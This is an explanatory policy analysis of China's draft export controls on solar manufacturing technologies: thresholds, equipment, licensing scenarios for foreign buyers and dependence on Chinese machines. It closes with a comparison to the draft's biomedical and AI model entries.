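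All four of Lü's figures, including the 20,000 tonnes for a silane line, match the draft's thresholds. He spoke a few days after the draft was published and may have chosen round numbers to fit. If his description is accurate, the ministries set the thresholds at the best that Chinese plants can do. Foreign producers such as Wacker in Germany also use the Siemens process, but Lü counts only one plant abroad, in Oman, as using the Chinese version. Chinese companies equipped and staffed that plant, which has stopped production because its costs were too high.

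### Rods and wafers

The draft would restrict the technology for two steps in making wafers, growing a silicon crystal and machining it into a block. To grow the crystal, a manufacturer melts polysilicon in a quartz crucible at more than 1,400 °C, dips in a seed crystal, and slowly pulls it upwards while turning it. The silicon that freezes onto the seed continues its crystal pattern, forming a single crystal rod several metres long. Electrons travel further in a rod with few defects, which makes the finished cell more efficient. Machines then cut off the rod's ends, trim it into a block with flat sides, and polish it. Published accounts give no figures for either step, although Yicai Global reports that the restricted polysilicon, wafer and cell technologies all have thresholds of capacity, size or process.

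A saw then slices the block with hundreds of loops of thin wire covered in diamond grit. Each cut turns a layer of silicon about 50 micrometres (0.05 millimetres) thick into dust.

The finished cells in current production are much thicker than the ban's limit. 人民网's *一片光伏电池的“闯关”之路* (2026) describes a factory in Yibin, Sichuan, whose cells are 140 micrometres thick. LONGi, one of the largest Chinese solar companies, makes cells 130 micrometres thick, according to a promotional article in 第一财经. Cells of 70 micrometres are still limited to laboratories and special products. Chinese researchers have made bendable cells from wafers about 60 micrometres thick.

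Thinner wafers save silicon, but the saw wastes the same amount in each cut whatever the wafer's thickness. If each cut wastes 50 micrometres, a kilogram of silicon yields about 2.3 square metres of wafers at a thickness of 140 micrometres and 3.6 at 70, so halving the thickness produces only 58% more wafer area.

Thin wafers are difficult to make because they bend and vibrate under the saw, and a tiny crack at the edge can split one in a later machine. Factories process thousands of wafers an hour, so even a small rise in breakage offsets the saving from thinner wafers. Silicon also absorbs infrared light weakly, so more of it passes through a thin wafer unused. Good mirrors and surface textures recover part of this loss. But electrons have less silicon to cross in a thin wafer, which improves the voltage.

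The economic case for thinner wafers has weakened for ordinary solar panels. Shen Wenzhong, who heads the solar energy institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said at a LONGi event in July that silver now costs module makers more than silicon does. Weight matters more for satellites, drones and other things that fly. A square metre of silicon weighs 326 grams at a thickness of 140 micrometres and 163 grams at 70. This weight saving makes the thin-wafer ban one of the easier ones to defend on security grounds.

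The restricted entry for "ultra-thin, large" wafers must include some wafers thicker than 70 micrometres, or it would add nothing to the ban. If its upper limit is just below 130 micrometres, most current production would be exempt, but if the limit is above 140, a Chinese company would need a licence to teach almost any modern wafer process abroad.

### TOPCon, heterojunction and back-contact cells

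When light hits silicon, it knocks an electron loose and leaves a gap, called a hole, which also moves through the crystal. The cell produces current if electrons and holes reach separate metal contacts. If they meet on the way, they recombine and their energy turns into heat. This happens most readily at the wafer's surfaces, especially where metal touches silicon. Much of the past decade's progress has come from keeping the metal away from the silicon while still letting current through.

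In a **TOPCon** (tunnel oxide passivated contact) cell, a layer of silicon oxide one to two nanometres thick covers the back of the wafer. A film of silicon with added phosphorus covers the oxide, and the metal touches only this film. The oxide is so thin that electrons pass through it by quantum tunnelling, while holes mostly do not. TOPCon became the dominant design largely because manufacturers could adapt many of their older production lines to it. By 2026 the great majority of module capacity used TOPCon, according to 每经网's *三项光伏领域强制性国标出炉* (2026).

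A **heterojunction** cell has thin films of amorphous silicon, whose atoms have no regular order, on both faces of the wafer. The films repair the surface very well and give the cell a high voltage. But high heat damages them, so manufacturers have to work at around 200 °C and can't use ordinary silver paste, which needs a hot furnace. The low-temperature pastes contain a lot of silver, which is why the industry is interested in silver-coated copper grains.

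A **back-contact** cell has all its metal contacts on the rear, so no wires shade the front and more light gets in. The rear is more complicated as a result, because strips that collect electrons alternate with strips that collect holes, and the two must not touch. The design concerns only the position of the contacts, so a manufacturer can combine it with the surface protection used in TOPCon or heterojunction cells. Both heterojunction and back-contact cells have a much smaller share of production than TOPCon cells.

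The three types are close in efficiency. According to CITIC, the industry ministry's draft standards would require cells from new production lines to convert an average of at least 26.2% of sunlight into electricity if they are TOPCon, 26.0% if heterojunction and 26.6% if back-contact. For existing lines, the minimums would be 25.3%, 25.3% and 25.6%. LONGi says its newest back-contact cells reach 27.6% in production. The company set a record for silicon of 27.81% in April 2025, which may have risen slightly since.

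All three cell types were invented outside China. The Fraunhofer institute in Germany presented TOPCon in 2013, the Japanese company Sanyo sold heterojunction cells in the 1990s, and SunPower in California mass-produced back-contact cells in the 2000s. China's advantage is its machines, its suppliers and its experience of running the processes cheaply. Tan Youru, a solar analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, told The Paper that production lines abroad lag clearly behind the leading Chinese ones in efficiency, running costs and the share of good cells.

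The effect on TOPCon depends on what the draft means by "high-efficiency". With a threshold near 26.2%, companies could still move many existing production lines abroad without a licence. A threshold near 25.3% would require a licence for the industry's standard process and would affect more business than any other number in the solar part of the draft.

The draft would ban the export of **edge passivation**, a small addition to these designs. Manufacturers usually cut finished cells in half before wiring them together, because half a cell carries half the current, which reduces the heat lost in a wire to a quarter. The cut exposes an edge of bare silicon, where electrons and holes recombine. Edge passivation adds a thin coating that prevents some of this recombination. The gain is modest, but a factory can add the step to an existing production line.

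The threshold for p-type heterojunction cells looks too low. Wafers are n-type if the manufacturer adds an element that supplies spare electrons, and p-type if it adds one that supplies holes. The industry has moved to n-type, and the industry ministry's draft drops p-type single-crystal cells from its standards. The export draft would restrict p-type heterojunction cells with an efficiency of 23% or more, which is more than two points below the minimum for an existing n-type line.

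The difference comes from the use of solar cells in space, where fast particles from the sun and the Earth's radiation belts damage them. P-type silicon generally tolerates this better. The draft also gives an efficiency threshold of 20.5% under AM0, the spectrum of sunlight above the atmosphere, which is used to rate cells for space. This sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, against 1,000 in the standard test for use on the ground. A cell at the space threshold therefore produces more power despite its lower efficiency, about 279 watts per square metre against 230 for a cell at the ground threshold. 东方财富网 reports that the industry regards p-type heterojunction and perovskite tandems as the leading designs for space in the short to medium term.

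### Perovskites and tandem cells

A silicon cell without concentrating lenses can convert at most 29.4% of sunlight to electricity. This limit follows mainly from silicon's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron, which is 1.12 electronvolts. Light with less energy passes through, while light with more frees one electron and loses the excess as heat. A particle of green light carries about 2.25 electronvolts, so about half its energy is lost. Some freed electrons are also lost to recombination, even in a perfect crystal.

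A tandem cell gets past this limit by dividing the light between two materials. The upper cell has a larger band gap and absorbs the higher-energy blue and green light. The lower cell, usually silicon, absorbs the red and infrared light that passes through. An upper cell with a band gap of 1.68 electronvolts wastes only a quarter of the green light's energy. The theoretical efficiency limit for such a pair is about 43%.

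Perovskites, a group of materials that share a crystal structure, suit the upper cell well. Those used in solar cells usually combine lead with iodine, bromine and an organic or caesium ion. Manufacturers can raise the band gap to the value they want by using more bromine. The film is less than a micrometre thick, and a machine can deposit it from a solution.

LONGi announced a tandem cell with 35.5% efficiency in July 2026. In the same month, 新浪's *小尺寸超高效叠层太阳能电池突破光伏“天花板”* (2026) reported a small cell of nearly 35% from Southwest Petroleum University and the company Tongwei. Record efficiencies usually come from cells about the size of a fingernail. Trina Solar reached 907 watts, or 29.2% efficiency, on a full panel of 3.1 square metres in June, according to 紫牛新闻's *打破晶硅极限！江苏这项“叠层”黑科技获省科技一等奖，2029年有望走进千家万户* (2026). That is close to the limit for a single silicon *cell* and well above the 24.4%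 that the industry ministry would require of new back-contact modules.

Tandems still have almost no share of the market. A film that is uniform over one square centimetre is hard to reproduce over three square metres, and perovskites and silicon expand by different amounts when heated. Moisture, heat and light also break perovskites down, but buyers expect a panel to last 25 years or more. Trina signed its first overseas order for tandem panels in June but expects small-scale mass production only in 2028 or 2029. Another Chinese company, CECEP Solar, plans to finish a 10-megawatt pilot line by the end of 2026 (钛媒体's *太阳能：10MW钙钛矿晶硅叠层电池中试线预计2026年底全面建成投用*). At Trina's 907 watts per panel, the line would make about 11,000 panels a year.

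China's lead is less secure here than in silicon. Chinese companies have the best results, but the British company Oxford PV shipped commercial tandem panels from its German factory in 2024 and licensed its patents to Trina for the Chinese market in 2025. Technology in this field has therefore moved into China as well as out of it. A ban could keep Chinese coating methods from foreign competitors, but it would not stop those competitors from developing their own.

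### Why are some technologies banned and others restricted?

Tan said the draft would ban exports of the most advanced technology, require a licence for leading technology in wide use, and leave anything slightly less advanced uncontrolled. This fits most of the list. Perovskite tandems and 70-micrometre wafers are ahead of the market, which TOPCon dominates. But novelty can't explain why the ministries would ban silane fluidised beds, which already produce a seventh of China's advanced polysilicon, or why they would put back-contact cells in the same entry as TOPCon, which is older and much more common.

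Military use is a worse guide to a technology's class, even though the ministry cites defence and spaceflight as reasons for the solar controls. Thin wafers and tandems have obvious uses in satellites and drones. But granular polysilicon has no military use that chunks from a Siemens furnace lack, since manufacturers melt both in the same crucible, and a plant that recycles silicon tetrachloride is no more useful to a military. The entry most clearly written for space, p-type heterojunction, is only restricted. If the ministry had ranked these technologies by military value, it would probably have controlled p-type heterojunction more strictly than granular polysilicon or silicon tetrachloride recycling.

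China's commercial lead explains more of the choices. Fluidised beds and large hydrogenation units lower the cost of polysilicon, and few companies outside China could build them at this scale. Edge passivation would let a foreign TOPCon factory close part of the gap with its Chinese competitors by adding one machine. By contrast, a ban on TOPCon equipment itself would come too late to keep the process in China, because foreign factories have already bought a good deal of it, and would hurt the Chinese companies that sell it. Tandems fit for a different reason, because they could reduce the value of much of China's advantage in silicon cells, and whoever masters their production first may lead the industry for the next decade.

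The explanation is weakest for rods and wafers. China has 96.4% of the world's wafer capacity, its highest share at any stage, yet three of the four wafer entries would restrict exports rather than ban them. The ministries may have judged that pulling and slicing silicon is too widely understood to ban. Chinese companies made a similar argument against an earlier plan to restrict wafer technology, which the ministries dropped in 2023.

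## Could factories abroad still get Chinese solar equipment and know-how?

Under the draft, foreign companies could still buy finished Chinese panels and production equipment below the thresholds. Chinese suppliers would need a licence to sell machines for the most efficient silicon cells, and could no longer sell machines for the perovskite tandem processes that the draft bans. Buyers of TOPCon lines face the most uncertainty, because it is unclear how efficient a line has to be before it needs a licence.

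### How a technology list comes to cover machines

The catalogue covers technology, while China ordinarily controls machines as goods, for instance through the dual-use list. But Announcement No. 48 states that the solar entries also include the key and core equipment that carries the listed technologies. CITIC Securities counts 17 classes of this equipment. They include reduction furnaces and fluidised-bed reactors for polysilicon, and the machines that pull and slice silicon crystals. For cells, they include several machines that deposit thin films, boron diffusion furnaces for treating the front of TOPCon wafers, and slot-die coaters, which can spread a perovskite solution over glass.

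Restricting exports of the process but not the equipment would achieve little, because equipment makers often develop the two together, tune the line in the customer's factory and guarantee the cells' efficiency. Chinese companies commonly sell foreign projects equipment, process, technical service and training as a package, according to the article from The Paper on 东方财富网. An analyst told the newspaper that for many production steps the core technology is in the equipment.

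The draft covers a machine only if it belongs to a listed class and carries technology that reaches the threshold. According to the spokesperson's answer on solar technology, which the finance portal 金融界 published as *对于拟增列的光伏技术，主要有哪些考虑？商务部回应* (2026), other solar equipment is "in principle" outside the rules, which leaves room for exceptions. Both conditions are necessary because machines of the same class can do different jobs. Nearly every silicon cell factory has a plasma deposition machine, which forms a film from a gas, if only to apply the anti-reflective coating. The same class of machine also deposits the delicate films in a heterojunction cell.

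The second condition is easy to check for polysilicon, where the threshold is the capacity of a furnace or reactor. It is much harder to check for cells, because a cell's efficiency depends on the wafer, the metal paste and the skill of the operators as well as on the deposition machine. The p-type heterojunction entry refers to the *highest* efficiency, so a line could presumably fall under it because of its best cells, even if the average is below the threshold. An official might look at the efficiency that the supplier guarantees in the contract. A supplier could not get round the rule by guaranteeing slightly less than the threshold and improving the line after delivery, because improving a line abroad also needs a licence if it involves listed technology.

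The Paper reports that the heterojunction and perovskite entries also cover the technology for *building* the equipment. A Chinese equipment maker that wanted to make heterojunction machines in Germany would therefore need a licence to take its designs there. It could not take designs for machines that use the banned perovskite processes at all.

### Spare parts, software, engineers and used lines

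Factories abroad that already have Chinese production lines will need parts for years, because quartz tubes crack and heaters burn out. A spare tube is not a listed machine, so going by the spokesperson's wording, it should be free to export. A new reaction chamber is a harder case because it may make up most of the machine, and a better-designed one would upgrade the line.

The controls seem to cover at least some software. The China Photovoltaic Industry Association describes the controlled technology as a package of equipment, drawings, algorithms and process documents. By that description, a file with the temperatures and gas flows for a high-efficiency process would count as technology even if the supplier emails it long after shipping the furnace. Suppliers also adjust machines over the internet. Restoring lost settings looks like a repair and loading better ones like an upgrade, but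 the ministries have not said where they would draw the line.

The rules clearly cover an engineer whom a Chinese supplier sends to Gujarat to install a listed machine, because the licence requirement extends to installation and upgrading. It is unclear whether the licence for the machine would also cover the engineer's work, or for how long. The catalogue probably does not cover an engineer who resigns and takes a job with the Indian factory, because a job is not obviously trade, investment or technical cooperation. The former employer would have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law.

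The market for used lines may grow, because some existing TOPCon lines may fall short of the industry ministry's proposed minimum of 25.3%. If the export threshold is at or above that level, Chinese factories could sell those lines abroad without a licence. Such a line might be good enough for a foreign buyer with little money.

Some used production lines have already left China. If a Chinese company sells machines from its factory in Vietnam to an American buyer, no equipment leaves China, and the Regulations have no rule on re-exports. The buyer would still want Chinese engineers to reinstall the line, and their help could need a licence.

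### A module buyer in Europe

A German solar developer could import Chinese panels as before. It would need no Chinese licence, and its supplier would not have to register the sale, even for perovskite tandem panels. The developer could take a tandem panel apart and analyse its layers, but it would learn little about how to coat thousands of panels evenly.

### An Indian company that orders a TOPCon line

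Once the ministries adopt the draft, a Chinese supplier could still freely export a TOPCon line to an Indian company if the line's efficiency was below the threshold. Above it, the supplier would need a licence and would have to obtain the first approval before negotiating a price. In either case, the supplier would have to leave out any machine for edge passivation, because the draft bans the export of that step. Without that machine, the Indian factory would lose a little efficiency but could still make good cells.

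Until the ministries adopt the draft, the supplier only has to register the listed machines that carry above-threshold technology. *Beyond Solar Panels* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, advises buyers to find out which parts of a contract need registration, which may later need approval, and what happens if the approval never comes. The last question matters because a company that has paid for a whole production line has little use for part of it.

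The bigger risk is that the authorities refuse an application. The industry association says they usually approve ordinary applications that do not harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. An Indian factory built to replace Chinese cells could plausibly harm China's development interests. China had also curbed exports of solar manufacturing technology to India before the draft, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026). Approval for an Indian buyer therefore looks less certain than the association suggests.

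### A Chinese manufacturer that builds its own factory abroad

The draft has no announced exception for a Chinese solar cell maker's own factories abroad. The Regulations count investment as a way of exporting technology, and a foreign subsidiary is a recipient abroad even if its Chinese parent owns all of it. The concession for deals that leave ownership in China applies only to biomedicine.

The manufacturer would therefore need a licence to equip the factory for high-efficiency TOPCon, and perhaps another each time it improved the process. It could not install edge passivation or a tandem line covered by the ban, so its foreign factory would fall behind its factories at home. During the interim period, it has to register both the listed machines and the permission it gives the subsidiary to use its technology.

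Joint ventures would probably face closer scrutiny than wholly owned factories. The industry association complains that some countries make foreign investors share their core processes and forbid them to hold a majority. In 2024, for example, JinkoSolar agreed to take 40% of a Saudi venture to make 10 gigawatts (GW) of cells and modules a year, and TCL Zhonghuan agreed to take 40% of another to make 20 GW of wafers. (Factories measure their output by the power a year's production could generate in full sun.) An official who wanted to keep know-how under Chinese control would have more reason to refuse such a venture a licence.

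### An American order for heterojunction equipment

Heterojunction cells are on the restricted list, so an American company's supplier would need a licence if its equipment reached the threshold, whereas now the supplier only has to register. The known threshold applies to p-type cells, which suit satellites. A production line for n-type cells used on the ground may have a different threshold. The American company could not later turn its cells into tandems by adding a Chinese machine for a banned perovskite process.

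| Buyer | Outcome under the draft | Interim registration today |
|---|---|---|
| European buyer of finished modules | Free | Not needed |
| Indian company ordering a TOPCon line | Licence above the threshold, free below it; ban on edge passivation | Needed for listed technology and equipment |
| Chinese manufacturer's own cell factory abroad | Licence for high-efficiency silicon cells; ban on edge passivation and listed tandem processes | Needed for listed technology and equipment |
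| US company ordering heterojunction equipment | Licence above the threshold, free below it | Needed for listed technology and equipment |

Controls on heterojunction equipment were no surprise to the industry. Early in 2026 a source told The Paper that regulators were considering type-by-type guidance on exports of advanced solar equipment. The trade press then reported that local planning authorities had urgently called in equipment makers in early April to ask about their exports. MOFCOM later met some makers of equipment and the main solar materials to hear their views on controls. Reuters also reported in April that officials had held initial talks with manufacturers.

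By May the reports had become more specific. Huang wrote in *How China’s HJT curb accelerates domestic consolidation and redefines solar competition*, an article for the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, that China was reportedly planning targeted export rules for heterojunction equipment, and linked the debate to aerospace. The October draft is far wider, covering twelve technologies from polysilicon to tandem cells, but it restricts heterojunction exports rather than banning them.

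The reports followed a burst of American interest. Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, each aim to build 100 GW of solar manufacturing capacity, Tesla for use on the ground and SpaceX for use in space. According to The Paper, Musk's team visited several Chinese solar companies, and hopes of large orders encouraged equipment makers that were short of work. Neither The Paper nor the October Reuters report mentions a signed contract. Reuters wrote that the curbs could threaten plans by Tesla and other American companies to expand production in the United States.

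A 2022 order shows that large sales are realistic. The Chinese equipment maker Suzhou Maxwell agreed to supply India's Reliance Industries with heterojunction lines for 4.8 GW of cells a year. A 100 GW Tesla factory would need about twenty times as much equipment.

One analyst told The Paper about a rumour that Americans were the real customers behind some of India's equipment imports. If that is true, the ministries would have to catch such a sale when the machines leave China, because the Regulations do not cover the machines after that. Officials could refuse a licence on suspicion, but they could not refuse an export on those grounds if it only required registration.

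### How far other countries depend on Chinese equipment

China's share of solar manufacturing equipment is less well documented than its share of solar factories. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that the ten largest suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment were all Chinese. Companies in Germany, South Korea and the United States still make machines for some steps. But Meyer Burger, a Swiss company that had led the West in heterojunction equipment before it switched to making panels, became insolvent in 2025.

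India has the largest gap between its capacity to make solar modules and its capacity to make the cells that go into them. Its module capacity reached 233 GW in June 2026, with another 135 GW planned, but its factories were running at only 35–40% of capacity, according to *India’s 233 GW solar module manufacturing capacity* (Das, 2026). At that rate they would need 82 to 93 GW of cells a year. *Solar Manufacturing Crisis Threatens India’s 2030 Renewable Energy Goals* (China Money Network, 2026) gives a government estimate of 27 GW of cell capacity and an industry estimate that only 16 to 18 GW is operational. By the industry's estimate, India's cell factories could supply about a fifth of what its module makers use. About 95% of India's imported cells come from China.

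India can't easily close this gap without foreign machines. The government think tank NITI Aayog warned that the country relies on imports, especially from China, for polysilicon, wafers and key capital goods, according to Das in *India’s solar PV manufacturing capacity hits 100 GW*. A December study by the Centre for Science and Environment, a New Delhi research group, also found that India depends heavily on imported components and upstream technology, according to Down To Earth's *What is India's solar manufacturing ecosystem?* (2026).

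The United States has a similar imbalance on a smaller scale. In late 2025 it could make more than 50 GW of modules a year but only about 3 GW of silicon cells. Hanwha Qcells, a South Korean company, planned 3.3 GW of wafer and cell capacity in Georgia, far below Musk's targets. By 2030, the European Union wants to make 40% of the clean energy equipment it installs each year. Its main cell project, the 3Sun factory in Sicily, has a planned capacity of 3 GW of heterojunction panels. The two Saudi ventures would add more cell and wafer capacity than these American and European projects combined, and both rely on a Chinese partner.

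### Would new factories be slower and dearer to build?

Several people in the Chinese industry told The Paper that factories abroad would take longer to buy equipment, tune their processes and reach a good yield. Brokerage research summarised by 中财网 makes the same forecast, particularly for the United States and India. CITIC Securities expects the controls to slow capacity growth and technological improvement abroad. These forecasts are plausible, but brokers were recommending shares in the Chinese companies that would benefit, and none of the reports estimates the length of the delay or the extra cost.

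The Indian credit rating agency India Ratings expects delays or higher costs for companies adding ingot and wafer plants, particularly those just starting to invest, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 12 Solar Manufacturing Technologies* (2026). This is consistent with the draft catalogue, because a company with its machines already in place needs only parts and service, whereas one that has yet to order may need a licence for each main machine.

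India's experience in 2026 is the best evidence of what restricted access can do, because China was already withholding technology from the country. Reuters' *India's solar push idles factories unable to shake reliance on China* (2026) reports that Indian panel makers shut factories while they waited up to eight months for domestic components. One of them, Icon Solar, cut production from 3.2 GW to 1 GW because it could not get cells, according to China Money Network. Panels with Indian cells cost almost twice as much as panels with Chinese ones.

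The Chinese curbs were only part of the cause. India had set a deadline of June 2026 for using domestic cells, long before its factories could make enough of them, and later granted some projects a waiver until December. Rajan Kalsotra of EUPD Research expects building up production to take three to five years, citing the need for capital as well as technology partners. The Indian government expects enough cell capacity within six months. If the government is right, the curbs have done much less damage than the closures suggest.

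Chinese equipment does not guarantee success either. The Chinese-equipped polysilicon plant in Oman, which can make 100,000 tonnes a year, started production in February 2026 but had shut down by October because of high costs. Tan Youru of BloombergNEF told The Paper that experience, skilled workers and cheap, reliable energy also matter. Factories abroad thus already cost more to run than Chinese ones. The draft would add to that disadvantage but would not be its main cause.

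### How much technology would stay available?

Tan also makes the best case that foreign manufacturers could still build a local industry under the draft, though not one that matches the best Chinese factories. In Tan's view, the slightly less advanced equipment that the draft would not restrict can still be competitive abroad.

Chen Gang, chairman of the Chinese cell maker Aiko, argued in 第一财经 that China had set no barriers to mature technology and equipment, and that requiring a licence was not a ban. He conceded that equipment exporters might face some short-term pain. An unnamed solar executive made the point about mature technology in almost identical words in The Paper and Global Times, so the three articles probably reflect a single opinion. Aiko is known for back-contact cells, which are on the restricted list, and it would gain if foreign competitors had trouble making them.

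The argument depends on what counts as mature, and for TOPCon that depends on the efficiency threshold. The industry association says officials approve most applications, but that assurance would not apply to the five banned technologies. The association describes perovskite production as restricted, but the draft bans the perovskite processes it lists.

Both views could be right, but about different buyers. A company building its first cell factory should still find a Chinese supplier if it will accept an older design, but one that wants to compete with LONGi or Trina on efficiency would have to wait for a licence and might not get it.

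### Could other countries develop their own?

A foreign company that can't buy a Chinese machine may pay someone else to develop an equivalent. Chinese wafer makers warned of this when they opposed the controls proposed in 2022. For ordinary silicon cells, the cost strongly discourages this. A new supplier would have to match machines that Chinese companies have improved over hundreds of production lines, and its customers would still have to compete with cheap Chinese panels.

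A large solar manufacturer can do without Chinese silicon technology. The American company First Solar, which has more than 10 GW of annual capacity in the United States, makes its panels from thin films of cadmium telluride instead of silicon wafers. But it has worked on its process for more than twenty years, and no other company makes such panels on a comparable scale.

Perovskites offer newcomers a better chance, because Chinese companies have not reached mass production of tandems either. Foreign developers are behind on efficiency but could still catch up. In June 2024, Oxford PV announced a panel of about 1.6 square metres with an efficiency of 26.9%. Trina's June 2026 panel reached 29.2% and was nearly twice as large. Among full-size tandem cells, Hanwha Qcells reported 28.6% in December 2024, and LONGi reported 33% on a somewhat smaller cell six months later.

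Equipment is also less of a bottleneck for perovskites, because German and Japanese companies build slot-die coaters, which battery and display manufacturers use too. In Japan, Sekisui Chemical plans a 100-megawatt line for flexible perovskite films in 2027, with ten times the capacity of CECEP's Chinese pilot line. Sekisui's films are single-layer cells, however, and much less efficient than tandems. A ban on exporting Chinese perovskite technology would give such companies more time to find customers at home, but it would not protect them from Chinese tandem panels, which could still be exported under the draft.

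## Do the biomedical and solar entries follow one principle?

The 17 entries do not follow a single principle. For the most advanced solar processes, the draft largely keeps reusable capabilities in China while letting products, and licences for products, go abroad. Drug platforms are also reusable capabilities, but a Chinese company could license them abroad in full as long as it remained the owner.

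In this description, a capability is anything a company can reuse to make further products, such as a cell-culture process or a furnace design. A product is what the company makes with it, such as a dose of medicine or a solar panel, and a product licence is permission to make or sell one particular product. If the description is right, a foreign company should be able to buy or license the product without trouble, but should be able to get the capability only with the Chinese government's approval, if at all.

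### Who reads the draft this way?

The distinction between platforms and products comes from commentary on the biomedical entries, especially Kang Zisheng's comparison of a platform to a hen and a drug to an egg. Kang thinks the platform has to stay in China, while the lawyer Wang Han thinks its owner may license it abroad. Wang told 第一财经 that the regulators encourage companies to trade technology for market access, earning licence and manufacturing fees while the technical base stays in China.

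Both were talking about medicine. Ren Qing, a partner at Global Law Office in Beijing, commented on all three fields in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). He said the ministries had limited the additions to core, foundational and advanced technologies. Those terms describe how important and new a technology is, and a technology can be both without being reusable in Kang's sense.

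### The two sectors side by side

| | Biomedicine | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Under control | Drug platforms, methods for finding new targets, techniques for altering pathogens | Processes from polysilicon to cells, and for perovskite and tandem panels |
| Free | Medicines, licences for single drugs, platform licences and contract work | Panels and other products, and most processes below the thresholds |
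| What decides the outcome | For drug platforms, whether ownership leaves China | Mostly whether the technology reaches a threshold |
| Machines | No mention in the announcement's main text | Under control if they belong to a listed class and carry above-threshold technology |
| Licences that leave ownership in China | Exempt for platforms, automatic licence for target technologies, no exception for pathogens | No easier treatment announced |

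Two similar hypothetical contracts show how differently the sectors are treated. Suppose a company in Shanghai lets a Swiss drugmaker use its whole siRNA platform for twenty years. It hands over the manuals and trains the Swiss chemists to design drugs against any suitable gene in the liver. Suppose also that a Chinese polysilicon producer lets a Saudi company use its silane fluidised-bed process on the same terms, for a line of 20,000 tonnes a year. Both Chinese companies keep their patents and trade secrets, and both have taught a foreign company something it can reuse. On the spokesperson's wording, the first contract would be unrestricted and the second illegal. The deciding test therefore can't be reusability, which would rule out both contracts, or ownership, which would allow both.

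The prediction about products holds in both sectors, since the spokesperson said the controls do not cover goods made with the listed technologies. But this is weak evidence for a principle behind the October draft, because the catalogue is a list of technologies and its older entries also exclude products. The July 2025 battery entry, for example, covers the preparation of cathode material but not the material itself. To control solar panels, the ministries would have needed a different instrument, such as the dual-use list.

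Product licences are harder to compare because solar has no close equivalent to a licence for a single drug. The rights to a drug are largely patents on a molecule and the results of clinical trials. A company can sell these without the methods it used to find the molecule, even if it also has to explain how to manufacture the drug. A licence for a type of solar cell, such as Oxford PV's licence to Trina, lets the licensee use a production process or design to make any number of cells. This difference makes the lack of a product-licence exception for solar less surprising.

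This does not explain why solar also lacks an exception based on ownership. The ministries could have exempted a factory in Vietnam wholly owned by a Chinese manufacturer. The parent would still own the process and decide who else could use it, which is more control than a drug company has after licensing its platform to a competitor. Yet the draft would treat that factory like any other recipient abroad.

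The biomedical and solar entries may differ on machines because much of the solar manufacturing process is built into the production line, and Chinese companies build most of the world's lines. In siRNA drugs, the 2023 study from Tsinghua University found that China depended heavily on foreign instruments. China would gain little by stopping exports of machines that foreign companies already make.

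### Pathogens, targets and ordinary solar cells

The pathogen entry has little to do with platforms in the commercial sense. Chinese companies do sell products in this field, such as a hepatitis E vaccine of which, according to 第一财经, they had exported 149,000 doses by the end of 2025. Nothing in the draft would stop those exports. But a ban on platforms would allow for licences, and this ban has no announced exception for them. The distinction between product and capability also does not hold for microbes, because a strain that a laboratory has made more infectious is a product of the technique, and anyone who has it can grow more. China controls dangerous strains through the dual-use list, so a general freedom to export products would not free those strains for export.

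The ministries put target discovery in the restricted class, but if they had ranked technologies by reusability, they would have prohibited it. A good screening system can find many targets, and each target can lead to several drugs, so the technology is at least as reusable as a manufacturing process.

The technology that most solar factories use also fits the description badly. TOPCon is the industry's standard process, and a manufacturer that learns it can make cells for years. The draft would restrict only the high-efficiency version. The claim about capabilities is therefore true of solar only in a weaker form. The ministries would keep some of the best processes in China, review exports of other advanced ones and leave older ones unrestricted.

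### The comparison with AI models

The AI entries at first appear to support the platform-and-product reading. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to let the customer use it through an app or an online service. This is similar to the difference between selling a solar panel production line and selling the panels.

Control over the model seems to matter more than ownership, which can't be the test because a customer who installs a model usually gets only permission to use it. According to CCTV News (央视新闻), a company that installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence, because the ministries regard the risk as relatively manageable. A Chinese solar manufacturer with its own factory abroad has been offered no such relief.

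Two of the AI concessions contradict the reading that the ministries' main aim was to keep reusable capabilities in China. The spokesperson said the controls don't cover lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device, although the customer then has a working model and not just its answers. A company that wants to release a listed AI technology as open source could also get an automatic licence, even though anyone who can download the technology would then have it and the company couldn't take it back. The spokesperson explained the second concession as support for an open-source ecosystem, which is a separate policy.

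At least one of the AI bans also resembles the pathogen entry more than the drug platforms. Global Times reports that the ministries would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government affairs. These technologies could expose secrets or help an attacker. The prohibited class therefore includes both technologies that are dangerous in the wrong hands and technologies that are mainly valuable, so no single explanation based on platforms and products fits both.

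### Is ownership the real test?

Ownership explains the biomedical entries better than capability does. A Chinese company could license a platform or use it for foreign customers but could not sell it. A target technology would qualify for an automatic licence if its owner licensed it out, but would need an ordinary licence if its owner sold it. Wu Zhaohui, vice-chairman of the China Medicinal Biotech Association, told 第一财经 that the draft aims to prevent a loss of control over core technology without obstructing normal business. Shao Liming, a professor of pharmacy at Fudan University, spoke of preventing the *permanent* loss of underlying technology, which a licence with an end date does not cause.

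This use of ownership changes what a ban means. CSET, which translated the catalogue as it stood in July 2025, describes prohibited technologies as ones that may not leave China "under any circumstances". Under the October draft, a prohibited drug platform could leave in ordinary circumstances. Judging by the announced exceptions, only the pathogen entry among the five would still be an absolute ban.

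But ownership explains four of the 17 entries and none of the solar ones, probably because the ministries are worried about different losses. When a Chinese company licenses out a drug platform, the licensee can use the methods and the Chinese owner still has them. The biomedical rule allows this, so it seems intended to keep China from losing the platform. The solar rule would forbid a similar licence for a banned process, even though the Chinese company would lose nothing it owns, so it seems intended to keep the process out of foreign factories. A foreign factory with the best equipment competes directly with Chinese exporters, whereas a foreign drugmaker usually pays its Chinese licensor a share of sales.

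### Does the draft protect only the newest technology?

Ren's word "advanced" suggests that novelty is another possible principle, and it explains several features that ownership does not. The solar thresholds exclude older processes, and the restricted target entries apply only to new targets. The ministries also plan to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which makes sense only if novelty is one of the reasons for listing them.

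In solar, the main exceptions are p-type heterojunction cells, which have a low efficiency threshold, and processes already in large-scale use, such as silane fluidised beds. The drug platforms are a bigger problem because published accounts give no performance threshold for them. A CAR-T process that takes two weeks would seem to be banned just like one that takes a day. Without a threshold, officials would also have no obvious way to decide when a platform had become outdated.

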